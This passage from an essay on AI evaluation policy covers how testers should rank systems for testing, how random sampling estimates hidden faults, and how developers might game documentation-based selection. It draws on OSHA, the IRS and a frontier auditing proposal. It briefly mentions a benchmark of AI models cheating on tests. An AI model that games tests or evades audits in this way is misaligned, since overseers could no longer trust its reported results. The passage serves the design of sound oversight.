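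If the tester ignores cost, the hospital tool comes first. Which order is better depends on the budget. A tester with a budget of 1 can afford either the agent or the hiring tool, and should choose the agent. With a budget of 2, testing the hospital tool alone is worth 4.0 million, compared with 2.75 million for testing the other two, so following the priority column would be a mistake. A budget of 3 covers the agent and the hospital tool. Dividing by cost works well when the budget covers many tests, but a tester who can afford only a few should compare the total value of each combination that fits the budget.

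The order also depends on guesses. If the agent's probability of a fault were 0.19 instead of 0.25, the hospital tool would rank above it. Severity is the hardest figure to defend, since somebody has to decide how many wasted afternoons are as bad as one missed diagnosis. Writing the numbers down at least lets other people see and dispute that decision.

Documents enter the formula through P. The tester starts with the base rate and adjusts it according to how much more common a signal is among faulty systems than among sound ones. In Ren and colleagues' data on medical devices, 70% of recalled devices and 43% of the others had no reported clinical study. If missing evidence were an equally strong signal for AI agents, and 20% of all agents had the fault, the probability for an agent without evidence would be

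(0.2 × 0.70) / (0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.43) = 0.29.

The formula leaves out whether anyone would fix a fault that a test found. A tester might therefore prefer to test systems from developers who respond to criticism. The OSHA study suggests this omission may not matter much, since choosing workplaces by how much they would improve prevented only slightly more injuries than choosing them by predicted injuries. But that result may not apply to AI, because most AI testers, unlike OSHA, can't fine those who do nothing.

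### What a random share can show

Suppose a tester can afford to test 20 of 100 systems. The tester picks the 14 with the highest scores and finds seven faulty, then draws the other six at random from the remaining 86 and finds one faulty.

Horvitz and Thompson's method gives an estimate of how many of the 100 are faulty. The tester was certain to test the 14 targeted systems, so each fault among them counts once. Each of the other 86 had a 6 in 86 chance of selection, so the one fault found there counts 86/6 times, or about 14:

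7 + 86/6 = 21.3.

About two thirds of the estimated faults are therefore outside the targeted group, although the hit rate was 50% in that group and 17% among the random draws. Without the random share, the tester would have known of seven faulty systems but not whether these were nearly all of them or a small part.

Six draws give a very rough estimate. At 95% confidence, from 1 to 54 of the 86 could be faulty, which puts the total between 8 and 61. If 14 of the 86 are faulty, there is a one-in-three chance that six random draws will find none. The estimated total would then be seven, and the tester might wrongly conclude that every faulty system had been chosen by its score.

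The results also don't prove that the scores work. If the targeted systems were no more likely to be faulty than the others, at least seven of the eight faults would still fall in the targeted group by chance about 19% of the time.

More random draws would narrow the range. If the tester repeated the exercise five times and found five faults in 30 random draws, the estimate for the 86 would still be about 14, but the range would be between 5 and 30. This works only if the systems change little between rounds.

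Choosing some systems at random means missing some faults that targeted tests would have found. If the next six systems on the list had also had a hit rate of 50%, testing them would have revealed three faults instead of one. The real difference is probably smaller, because the hit rate should fall as the tester moves down the list.

The tester could also give riskier systems in the untargeted group a better chance of selection, as in Adaptive Bin Sampling. Suppose that 26 of the 86 look moderately risky and 60 look safe, and that the tester draws four of the 26 and two of the 60. If the one faulty system is among the four, it counts as 6.5 faulty systems (26/4) and the estimated total is 13.5. If it is among the two, it counts as 30 (60/2) and the total is 37. This approach tends to find more faults, but a single faulty system in the group that looked safe can nearly triple the estimate.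 The IRS simulation had the same trade-off, and the team reduced the spread of the estimates by guaranteeing each group a minimum chance of selection.

A test may also miss faults. The IRS adjusts its estimate of the tax gap upwards because even careful auditors overlook some unpaid tax. If an AI test detects only half of the faulty systems it is used on, the estimate of 21 should be about 43.

The right size for the random share depends on how much the tester already knows. The IRS has a score based on years of audits, and a 10% random share still removed much of the bias. An AI tester who has never checked whether documents predict faults has more reason to choose 30% or more of the systems at random in the first rounds, and could reduce that share if the targeted tests keep finding more faults than the random ones.

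### When developers know the rule

Once developers know how testers choose, they can change their documents instead of their systems. Suppose 20 of 100 systems are faulty, and 14 of the faulty ones and 30 of the sound ones have no safety section in their model cards. Testing the systems without the section gives a hit rate of 14 in 44, or 32%. If the developers of ten of those 14 faulty systems then add a section of standard text, the hit rate falls to 4 in 34, or 12%, which is lower than the 20% expected from random selection.

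Employers had a similar incentive under OSHA's programme. A workplace with an injury rate just above the cut-off for the primary list was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected within about two years than one just below it. If employers had been adjusting their reports to avoid inspection, an unusually large number of workplaces should have fallen just below the cut-off. Johnson and colleagues looked for such a cluster and found none.

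They offer two explanations. The cut-offs usually changed every year and applied to injury rates from two years earlier, so an employer filling in the survey couldn't know which figure would be safe. Misreporting was also risky, because OSHA checked a random sample of survey answers against the injury logs that employers must keep, and imposed large fines for inaccuracies. OSHA also put some workplaces on its list because they hadn't answered the survey or had reported very low injury rates.

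Keeping employers uncertain had a drawback. Workplaces just above the cut-off that were not inspected became no safer than those just below it. OSHA didn't tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so they had little reason to respond to the threat of inspection. A tester who wants developers to improve their systems in advance has to tell them tests are likely, but can keep the exact scoring rule private.

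AI testers can adopt most of OSHA's other precautions. They can change which missing items count against a system and include a few systems whose stated results look too good. They can also check a random sample of the claims in developers' documents. If a system card contains 40 checkable claims and eight are false, checking five at random would expose at least one false claim 69% of the time. If only two are false, the chance is 24%. A developer caught making a false claim should lose all the benefit of having documented its system, and the tester should raise P accordingly.

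Some claims can be checked using only the public product, but checking others, such as claims about how a company monitors its internal agents, requires access to the company's records and staff. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of frontier AI auditing that would provide this access. Outside auditors with secure access to confidential information would verify what leading developers say about safety and security. They would examine each company as a whole, including models that only its staff use.

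The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible.

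Several parts of the proposal are meant to keep companies from gaming audits. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming results that the company had selected, and would protect their criteria so that companies couldn't prepare for them. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

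The proposal would make developers' documents more trustworthy, but it covers only frontier companies, so a small firm selling a hiring tool would remain outside it. Some of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work from it. Their experience is a reason to take the practical details seriously, but their estimate of how much auditing the world needs perhaps deserves less weight.

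### Where AI differs from taxes and workplaces

The IRS can draw a random sample because it has a list of everyone who filed a return. AI testers have no complete register of systems, so the estimate of 21 faulty systems would apply only to the systems they had heard of. The IRS has a similar problem with people who file no return, but an employer or a bank often reports their income. Testers may have no such second source for an unregistered AI system.

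AI testers also have few past results to learn from. Johnson and colleagues had injury records for thousands of workplaces over ten years, and their model explained 68% of the variation in later injuries among workplaces left out of its training data. Gray Swan's test of cheating covers only 20 models, many of them closely related. For now, testers will mostly have to estimate P by judgement. They can check their judgement by writing down P before each test and comparing it with the results. If their judgement is good, about half of the systems they gave a P of 0.5 should turn out to be faulty.

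Tax and injury data also have the advantage of a common unit. An audit result is a sum of money, and a serious injury is one that keeps someone off work, so it makes sense to add up results across very different businesses. However, an AI test for biased hiring decisions does not show whether the same system leaks personal data. Testers therefore need a separate base rate for each fault, which means dividing an already small number of tests among them.

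Finally, a tax return for 2025 will be the same when an auditor opens it in 2027, but developers often update AI systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. If one system in ten changed significantly each month, about half of a tester's results would be out of date after six months. A major update is therefore a reason to move a system back up the list, even if it passed its last test and its model card hasn't changed.
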